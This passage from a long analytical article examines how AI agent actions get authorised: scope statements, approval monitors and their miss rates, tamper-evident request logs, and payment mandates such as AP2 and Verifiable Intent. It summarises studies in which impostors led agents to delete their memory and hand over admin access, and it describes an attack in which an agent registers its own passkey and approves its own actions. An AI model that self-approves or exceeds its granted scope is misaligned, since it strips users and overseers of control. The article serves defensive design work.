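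- Leakage is the share of unneeded calls that the checker would allow, weighted by potential harm. An irreversible payment to someone else counts 27 times as much as reading the wrong file.
- Sufficiency is the share of necessary calls that the checker would let through.

Sharma and colleagues tested five security systems and found two with almost the same leakage, though one completed 37 percentage points more of the users' tasks than the other. A scope statement could be given the same test before anyone relies on it.

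### When tool outputs help

Once the scope was explicit, reading the tool outputs became useful. Under the common procedure, scope statements reduced the average miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding tool outputs reduced it to 2%, and adding each object's current details reduced it to 1%.

The improvement was greatest for job cancellations, where the tool call often contains only an ID number and the owner's name may appear only in the results of an earlier search. Even when the request stated the rule, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations if they couldn't see tool outputs. When they could, they missed 4%.

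Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic gave it tool outputs along with the agent's messages. The messages may have had some effect, but the difference may also come from the requests. Anthropic tested it on real sessions, in which users had probably left much of the scope unstated. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, tool outputs also slightly raised the average miss rate when requests left much of the scope unstated.

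The two findings are therefore compatible. A checker can use tool outputs to identify an object, which helps when it has a rule to apply to that object. But tool outputs can also contain planted text, and Yang and colleagues didn't show the checkers any.

### Can anyone verify what a user wanted?

A complete scope statement would still leave the question of whether an action was what the user had in mind. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that no system should describe a user's intent as "verified". Their argument runs as follows:

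1. Before an action runs, a system can ask whether it follows the rules and whether it would do what the user wanted.
2. Whether it follows the rules has a definite answer. A system can predict that a purchase will stay within budget and confirm afterwards that it did.
3. Intent has no formal definition, and nobody can observe the user's state of mind. No later check can settle whether the action matched it.
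4. Feedback doesn't fill this gap. A user who accepts a result may only be tolerating it, and people's judgements depend on how things turned out.
5. A match with the user's intent is therefore always an estimate. Systems should report it as one, separately from a pass or fail on the rules.

One of their targets is the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard for signed payment instructions, although they have no quarrel with its cryptography.

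The conclusion is right if "verified" means "proved", but the lack of a formal definition doesn't rule out good evidence. Pain has no formal definition either, and doctors still learn a lot by asking patients about it. Courts regularly decide what the parties to a contract intended from what they wrote and did. If a user writes "keep the flight" and the agent cancels it, anyone can see that something went wrong without a theory of intent. Bhatia and Neuman allow for such evidence, since they want systems to estimate how well an action matches the user's intent. But they discuss the user's confirmation mainly as feedback after the agent has acted, when it is least reliable.

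Their worry about such feedback is reasonable. If an agent books the wrong night and the room turns out to be cheaper, the user may say it's fine. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note in *LiveAsset* that people often decide what they want only after seeing a result. They examined 331 messages in which users corrected or clarified a coding agent's work, and in 135 of them the user pointed out a problem without saying what they wanted instead. A later answer may therefore describe a preference the user didn't have at the start.

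A complaint is usually better evidence than acceptance. Someone may accept a booking they didn't ask for to avoid the trouble of changing it, but they have less reason to complain about one that matches their request. A complaint could still reflect a change of mind, so it helps to compare the complaint with the original message.

Confirming a request before the agent acts avoids the bias that comes from knowing the outcome. It can also replace a question about what the user intended with one about whether the agent followed a rule. Suppose the agent asks Alex, "Only your own files, or your colleagues' files too?", and Alex replies, "Only mine." The approver no longer has to guess what Alex meant, because Alex has set a limit that software can check by looking up each file's owner.

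An approver mainly needs to know what the user permitted, which may differ from what the user wanted. Alex might privately hope that a colleague's old files disappear without ever giving permission to delete them, or might permit a deletion and regret it the next day. People give permission through what they say or do, so a record can contain it. The words still need interpretation, since two people may disagree about which files are "stale". Someone who clicks "yes" without reading also gives much weaker permission than someone who answers a specific question.

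This also partly answers what Bhatia and Neuman call the calibration paradox. They say designers can't check how accurate an estimate of intent is, because they never learn what the user actually intended. But designers could ask users whether they permit specific actions, before revealing what the agent did, and compare the estimates with their answers. This would measure how well the estimates match what users say they permit, which is most of what an approver needs.

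### Why rules and estimates should stay separate

Bhatia and Neuman's advice to report rule-following separately holds up well, and Codex's checker shows what can happen otherwise. It rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, then combines the two. In the second run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, small or limited.

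The checker had identified these actions as probably unauthorised by the user but let them through anyway. Bhatia and Neuman also want a system to require more confidence before it does something permanent. That makes sense where the user's message leaves room for interpretation. But if Alex has written "only my files", deleting a colleague's file breaks a rule, even if someone could restore the file from a backup. The system should therefore check explicit limits first, and a low risk rating shouldn't override that check.

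Some gaps in a request appear only after the agent has started work. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user asks an agent to rent a flat, pay a holding deposit and send only the documents the application requires. After the agent pays the deposit, the letting agency's own agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit.

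The user's instructions covered the deposit and the documents but not what to do if protecting one meant losing the other. Some people would rather lose the money, while others would negotiate or hand over the documents. No scope statement is likely to cover every such choice. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that the system explain the trade-off and let the user decide before it abandons the application.

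### What a good restatement can do

Having the agent restate a request before acting is a practical way to find gaps in it. If the agent tells Alex, "I'll delete all stale experiment files for these tickets, including those owned by other people", Alex can object before any files are deleted. The original message wouldn't have prompted that objection because it didn't mention other people's files. Only the user can say whether the restatement is right.

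Restating a request can also help an agent plan. *RECAP* (Mitra, Zhang et al., 2025) presents 810 conversations in which a user's goal is vague, changes along the way or gets mixed up with other matters. In one example, a user wants to book a flight and get information about hotels. A planning model that received the raw conversation planned to book a hotel as well. A clear rewrite, such as "book a flight and gather information about mid-range hotels", shows that the user wants to book only the flight.

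For a sample of these conversations, the same planning model worked from the raw conversation, a general summary or a rewrite focused on the user's latest goals. People then compared the resulting plans in pairs. The table shows how often each version won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Conversation | Raw text: won / lost | General summary: won / lost | Focused rewrite: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
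| User changed the goal | 21% / 19% | 2% / 50% | 50% / 5% |
| Several goals | 14% / 38% | 19% / 29% | 40% / 7% |
| Irrelevant material | 24% / 21% | 12% / 33% | 31% / 12% |
| Missing details | 13% / 33% | 20% / 10% | 18% / 8% |
| Clear request | 11% / 25% | 16% / 11% | 20% / 11% |
| All conversations | 17% / 27% | 14% / 27% | 32% / 9% |

The focused rewrite helped most when the conversation contained the answer but made it hard to find. The general summary did very badly when users changed their minds, which suggests that a restatement must be written for the right purpose. In a separate test, the focused rewrite's advantage over the raw text grew as conversations got longer.

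These results support restatement as an aid to planning, but language models wrote the conversations, the planner was the older GPT-4o, and nobody ran the plans. People could also prefer a plan that includes an action the user never authorised.

The focused rewrite had no clear advantage when the user had left out details. Mitra and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting model sometimes mistaking a refinement of the user's goal for a change of goal. For permissions, a more serious problem is that the model was instructed to make "reasonable assumptions" when details were missing. A sensible guess may save time in planning. But if Alex's request is rewritten as "delete everyone's stale files", an approver who reads only the rewrite can't tell that a model guessed part of it.

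### Scope that the user has confirmed

An approver can therefore rely much more on a sentence that the user has confirmed. If the agent writes "Alex's files only", that is the agent's interpretation until Alex confirms it, when it becomes part of what Alex asked for.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested a system in which an agent had to state its goal for each action and quote the part of the user's message that supposedly authorised it. Software checked that the quotation was genuine, and a second model decided whether to allow the command. Agents made unauthorised changes in 2 of 96 runs, compared with 10 of 96 when the second model couldn't see the goal or the quotation.

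Part of this improvement came from agents doing less. When they could see the goal and quotation, they changed something in 9 runs instead of 20 and completed 7 tasks safely instead of 10. The experiment also illustrates Bhatia and Neuman's distinction. Software can establish that Alex wrote "delete the stale experiment files", but deciding whether those words cover a colleague's file takes judgement.

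Quoting the user seems to be of little use if nothing checks the quotation. In another condition, the researchers told the agent to declare its goal and quote the user's authorisation before each change, but nothing checked these declarations. The agent made unauthorised changes in 10 of 96 runs, compared with 15 of 96 without the instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 14 of the 30 runs in which the agent changed something contained any declaration.

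An approver can also allow only part of what an agent proposes. In the researchers' main design, the planning agent can only describe a step, and a second model writes the tool call for the part that the user's words support. When the researchers made the agent add harmless work that the user hadn't requested, this design completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 for the reviewer that could only approve or refuse. But on the ordinary ambiguous requests, the design allowed unauthorised changes in 10 of 96 runs, as many as the reviewer that was given only the command. The second model had no access to the files or jobs involved, so it couldn't check whether the agent had chosen the right ones.

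The surest way to find out what a vague request covers is to ask the user, but some agents do so far more often than others. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% to 45% of runs, while DeepSeek V4 asked in fewer than 2%. The rate also depends on the software around the model. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, perhaps by providing a tool for it.

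Agents asked more often as the target became less clear. They didn't consistently ask more often when the user's purpose was vague, and they didn't ask much more often when a mistake could do greater harm. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a missing target giving the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete. Asking mainly about unclear targets is a weakness in cases like Alex's, where the agent may think it has found the right files and not notice that their ownership matters.

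Asking users too often would bring back the fatigue that automatic approval is meant to reduce. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many questions it would take to get their scope statements from real users. A standing rule such as "never delete other people's files without asking" could settle many cases. For the rest, a question that offers a choice is probably better than a long restatement with a "yes" button, because Alex can approve a paragraph without reading it but has to think at least briefly to answer "Only your own files, or your colleagues' files too?"

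## Who keeps the record and who may change it

Once Alex answers "Only mine", that answer is part of the request, so the approver's record has to include it. Something other than the agent must write it down and confirm that it came from Alex. The argument's fifth premise is that whoever oversees the agent can arrange this.

### Capturing and storing the request

To keep an independent record, the program that receives the user's messages has to copy each one into the record, with the sender's identity and the time, before the agent handles it. aiAuthZ, an earlier system by the first author of *Approve What, Exactly?*, does part of this. Its gateway runs on a separate machine and ties every user message to an identity.

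Keeping the record on a separate machine matters because an agent that can run commands can often change files and databases on its own computer. When Kodathala and colleagues tried to tamper with pending approvals in Google's Agent Development Kit, none of the five mismatched confirmations they sent through its normal interface worked. But anyone who could write to its session database could change an action after the user had approved it. They could also change a copy of the user's request if it were stored there.

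The record should treat a correction as a new entry and leave the old one in place. A hash chain then makes later tampering visible. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the user's messages and *H* computes a short digest, the log stores

*d*₁ = *H*(*m*₁), and then *dᵢ* = *H*(*dᵢ*₋₁, *mᵢ*) for each later message.

Changing the first message changes *d*₁ and therefore every digest after it. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could recompute every digest, so the audit log in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway also uses a secret key to calculate them.

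If someone deletes the traveller's last message, "Keep the hotel and cancel the flight", the shorter chain is still valid. The deletion can be detected only if someone else has a copy of the latest digest.

### Who may add to the record

*Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers tried to mislead working agents, shows what happens when the wrong person answers an agent's question. Kodathala and colleagues summarise three of its cases. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person requesting it, who wasn't the owner. In another, someone changed their display name to the owner's, and an agent deleted its own memory and gave away administrative access. In the third, two agents rightly distrusted an email but tried to verify it by asking the account that might have been compromised.

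All of these agents tried to check, but they relied on names or channels that an impostor could control. An exact copy of the first conversation would have contained a stranger's "yes" where an approver expected the owner's. The record therefore needs proof of who sent each message.

Many agents have no such proof. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined four agent systems in the OpenClaw family, the software behind Summer Yue's assistant. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user was allowed to do. One supplied a chat number and the sender's first name, but it didn't verify the name, which two people could share.

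The same researchers tested ten models on 135 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same request and document, but one fact differed, such as whether the system had verified the document's author. The correct response was to act in one case and refuse in the other.

| What the system provided | Pairs with both cases right |
|---|---|
| No information about identity or permissions | 5.8% |
| Verified sources and a list of permissions | 49% |
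| The same, with software blocking every unauthorised call | 63% |

The 5.8% was luck, because without the extra information the two cases looked identical to the model. The 63% is a calculated upper limit. The remaining failures were authorised tasks that the models didn't carry out. The models date from the spring, and newer ones may do better. However, no model can tell from the text alone whether "yes, go ahead" came from the owner.

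Software outside the model can establish this by requiring a login and, for riskier changes, a passkey like the one that signs approvals on the user's phone in the ASU gateway. Passkey setup also needs protection. Kodathala and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent registers its own passkey for a user who doesn't have one, then approves its own actions.

Requiring a passkey for every message would be tiresome, and some messages carry more risk than others. It seems sensible to accept "stop" on weaker evidence of who sent it than "you may delete my colleagues' files too". An impostor could then halt the agent, and the user may lose a booking as a result, but the impostor couldn't widen the agent's permissions.

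### What ten agent systems record

In an October 2026 audit, Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten agent runtimes (the software that runs agents and their tools) handle approvals. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One runtime, smolagents, has no approval step, and two others have more than one approval mechanism. For each property, the table covers only the mechanisms they could test.

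| Property tested | Result |
|---|---|
| An approval covers only the action approved | 3 of 8 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| Nobody can use an approval twice | 2 of 7 passed; 5 allowed reuse after someone restored an earlier saved state |
| The runtime limits floods of approval requests | 0 of 7 passed |

None of the ten produces an approval record that a third party can verify. Each stores an approval as an unsigned marker in the run's state, equivalent to `approved = true`. A bank or auditor given that marker would have to trust whoever ran the system, because anyone with write access could have written it.

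The user's device can digitally sign the approval with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The older aiAuthZ system used a shared secret instead. This provides weaker evidence in a dispute because anyone who can check the record can also forge one. Even a signature doesn't show that the user saw an accurate description of the action.

The finding about records comes from reading the runtimes' interfaces, because no experiment could settle it. The audit also excludes the proprietary runtimes Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Developers can add signed records to any of the audited runtimes, so the fifth premise holds as a claim about what is possible, but the standard approval step doesn't give them an independent record.

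A signed approval to delete a file also doesn't record what Alex originally asked for. To connect the approval to that request, the receipt would have to include the digest of the relevant entry in the request record.

### Signing a purchase in advance

Payment companies have gone furthest in turning a user's permission into something other companies can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) reports that Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, in March 2026. Both companies have since contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, according to its chief technology officer, Kaushik.

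In both systems, the user's permission is a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase. If not, they sign an "open" mandate with limits, and the agent later "closes" it with a specific purchase.

The example data in AP2's *Payment Mandate* shows how this works. Suppose a user wants red running shoes from a shop called Demo Merchant if the price falls to $200 or less within the next hour:

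1. The agent tells the user what it thinks it should buy. It then drafts one open mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. The payment mandate allows up to 20,000 cents, names Demo Merchant as the only payee, expires after 3,600 seconds and includes the agent's public key.
2. A "trusted surface", which must be ordinary software without a language model, displays the limits. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface obtains the signature.
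3. The agent finds the shoes for $199. Demo Merchant signs a description of the order, and the agent signs closed mandates for that order and a payment of 19,900 cents.
4. The merchant checks the purchase mandate. The company that supplies the payment details, and the card network where there is one, check the payment mandate.
5. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence if someone disputes the charge.

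The payment check is simple arithmetic and matching, so it gives the same answer every time.

| What the agent tries to buy | Result of the payment check |
|---|---|
| Red shoes, $199, Demo Merchant, within the hour | Passes, since 19,900 ≤ 20,000 |
| Red shoes, $205, Demo Merchant, within the hour | Fails on price |
| Red shoes, $199, another shop, within the hour | Fails on payee |
| Red shoes, $199, Demo Merchant, two hours later | Fails because the mandate has expired |
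| Blue shoes, $199, Demo Merchant, within the hour | Passes |

The separate purchase mandate can list permitted items, which might exclude the blue pair, but software may not enforce a colour written as a description. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), still a draft, says software verifies the amount, payee and merchant, while product name, brand, colour and size provide "informational context". Its example request is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can refuse a $310 order or one from another shop, but not a racket that is too heavy for the user. This is why Bhatia and Neuman object to calling intent "verified".

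Verifiable Intent links the user, the agent and the purchase through a series of signatures:

| Signed by | What it establishes | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The company that issues the payment credential | Which device key belongs to the user | About a year |
| The user's device | The limits, and which agent may act within them | 24 hours to 30 days |
| The agent | The final purchase and payment | About five minutes |

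When the user approves the final purchase in person, the agent doesn't need to sign, and the user's signature lasts about 15 minutes.

### A signed restatement

A mandate meets two of the conditions for an independent record: the agent can't alter it after the user signs, and changing the limits requires a new signature. But the agent drafts it, so the first version is the agent's restatement of what the user asked for. If the user will be absent while the agent carries out the task, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat the task back before the user signs, so the user can correct it. If the user signs without reading, any mistake the agent made will look like the user's own instruction.

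Keeping the user's original message beside the mandate would make errors in the mandate easier to investigate. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a design in which the agent's provider keeps the user's words and converts them into limits, which the user approves. If the conversion turns out to be wrong, an investigator can compare the limits with the original words. AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants, so its mandates alone don't guarantee that anyone can make this comparison.

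The signature itself can also come from the agent's provider rather than the user. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows verifiers to accept mandates signed by either users or approved agent providers, and the key in its example is labelled `agent-provider-key-1`. A merchant who accepts a provider-signed mandate relies on the provider's assurance that the user agreed. That may be fine for a $199 pair of shoes, but it is a problem if the user later accuses the agent of overstepping, because the provider is then vouching for the user's agreement in a dispute about its own agent.

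Some limits also require someone to keep a running total. If the budget is *B*, the agent has already spent *S* and the next payment is *a*, the check is *S* + *a* ≤ *B*. With a budget of $1,000, the second of two $600 payments should fail. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's software enforces this only if the company using it saves the running total. Otherwise, the software compares each payment with the full $1,000, and both go through. Their attempts to disguise an amount or redirect a payment to another payee failed.

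### When several companies are involved

Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 and adds, "do not buy it". The agent buys one anyway. The provider's record contains the instruction, the retailer's record shows an order through the user's account, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three can be accurate without showing whether the user authorised the purchase. The agent may have used a login that the user approved weeks earlier, so the retailer would have had no sign of the new restriction.

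Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference, which every company records, and a signed set of limits, which the retailer checks before it accepts payment. The retailer would see that this task doesn't permit buying and refuse the order. The reference identifies the task but gives no permission by itself. It should expire quickly, since companies could use it to track the user.

Permissions can be passed between companies reasonably well because each agent can pass on only permissions it has. If the first agent may take the actions in *P*₁ and passes *P*₂ to a second agent, which passes *P*₃ to a third, then *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ *P*₃. For example, a user might let an assistant pay a deposit on a flat and send payslips to the letting agency. The assistant could ask a document service to send the payslips without giving it access to the money. Each company can check its own step without reading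 the user's conversation.

Bhatia and Neuman argue that a judgement about what the user wanted doesn't travel in the same way. Suppose the assistant estimates a 92% chance that sending six months of payslips matches the user's request, and sends that number to the agency's agent. The agency doesn't know what the user wrote or how the assistant arrived at 92%, and it has three options:

- It can trust the number, along with any mistake behind it.
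- It can try to make its own estimate, but it doesn't have the conversation.
- It can ask for the conversation, which may reveal why the user is moving or how much rent they could really afford.

They conclude that a bare score is worse than no score if the recipient trusts it, because a precise number looks like something the recipient could check. They only conjecture the stronger claim that companies may never be able to transfer this kind of trust without the underlying data.

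Sending the one sentence that grants the permission may work better than sending a score or a whole conversation. The assistant's provider could send "Send only the documents the application requires", for example, with proof that it came from the user. The agency would then know the actual limit and could ask the user about anything unclear. For a reply such as "yes, that one", the provider would also have to send the question the user was answering.

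The payment standards don't solve this yet. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover one shopping agent delegating to another. Claude Code's check on instructions to subagents works within a single product, where the checker can still read the user's messages. Once the task passes to another company, that company's checker may have only what the first company chose to send.

### Privacy and deletion

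A complete record of a user's requests can contain medical questions, family arguments and the names of people who never agreed to be in it. Storing it separately protects it from the agent but creates another collection of private text that someone could steal or misuse. Storage space is a minor concern by comparison, since two hundred messages a day at 500 bytes each would take up about 36 megabytes a year.

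The payment standards use selective disclosure to limit what each recipient sees. The signed mandate contains digests of certain details instead of the details themselves. To reveal a detail, the agent sends it with the random value used in its digest, and the recipient recomputes the digest to check that it matches. The random value prevents a recipient from working out an unrevealed short detail, such as a shop's name, by trying every possibility. A card network can therefore check the payment without seeing the shopping list. A request record could use the same method to release one message and keep the rest private.

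Users should also be able to delete old messages, but deletion can remove the only evidence of what they authorised. If the log computes its chain from a digest of each message, it can erase the text and keep the digest, and the rest of the chain still verifies. A user who kept a copy of the message could later prove that it matches the digest. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent settles how companies should resolve disputes, and AP2 also leaves open how long they should keep the evidence. A mandate may expire after an hour, but the customer might not notice the charge until the next card statement.

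### Outdated permissions and disputed messages

A signed permission can stay valid after the user has changed their mind. If the user tells the agent "forget the shoes" ten minutes after signing, the merchant still has no reason to refuse the $199 order. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

The merchant needs a way to find out that the permission has ended. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has proposed a shared service that could track a mandate's status, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. The service could also keep the running total for a budget. But it would put information about many people's purchases in one place, and a merchant might have to wait or refuse the sale if the service was unavailable.

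People may disagree about which message counts even when every message is available. A user might send "book it" from a phone while "wait until Friday" is still sending from their laptop. Two people who share an account might give opposite instructions. The record should show when each message arrived and which login it came from, but those details don't determine which instruction takes priority. The account holder has to set a rule for that beforehand, or the agent should stop and ask.

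The company that keeps the record may also be a party to the dispute. A log can be out of the agent's reach and still be under the control of the agent's provider, which might benefit if a message saying "do not buy it" were missing. Giving the user a signed receipt for each message, or at least the latest digest, would make it much harder for the provider to change the log unnoticed. Protecting the user against the provider requires this further step because the fifth premise concerns only separation from the agent.

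### The US bill on agents

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would make some record-keeping compulsory. The bill covers "custodial user agents", which act for people on large online platforms. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says it would require platforms to let users delegate access to such agents. The agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and accept duties to users that no contract could waive.

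The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would require an agent to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except for records the user has told it to delete. The agent must also follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and it can't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific consent, which the user can withdraw. The draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The introduced text may differ.

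These rules would help a user find out what an agent did, but the draft puts the agent in charge of the record and doesn't expressly require it to keep the user's original request. An agent told not to buy a shirt could misread the instruction, buy the shirt, and still comply by accurately recording the purchase. The draft also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying delegation and creating auditable records, and those standards could require more. According to Luitel, the introduced bill has a similar instruction but doesn't expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the final outcome across companies.

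The bill appears to have gone no further than the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, since the official U.S. Senate record lists only its introduction and its referral there. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Warner would have to reintroduce it.
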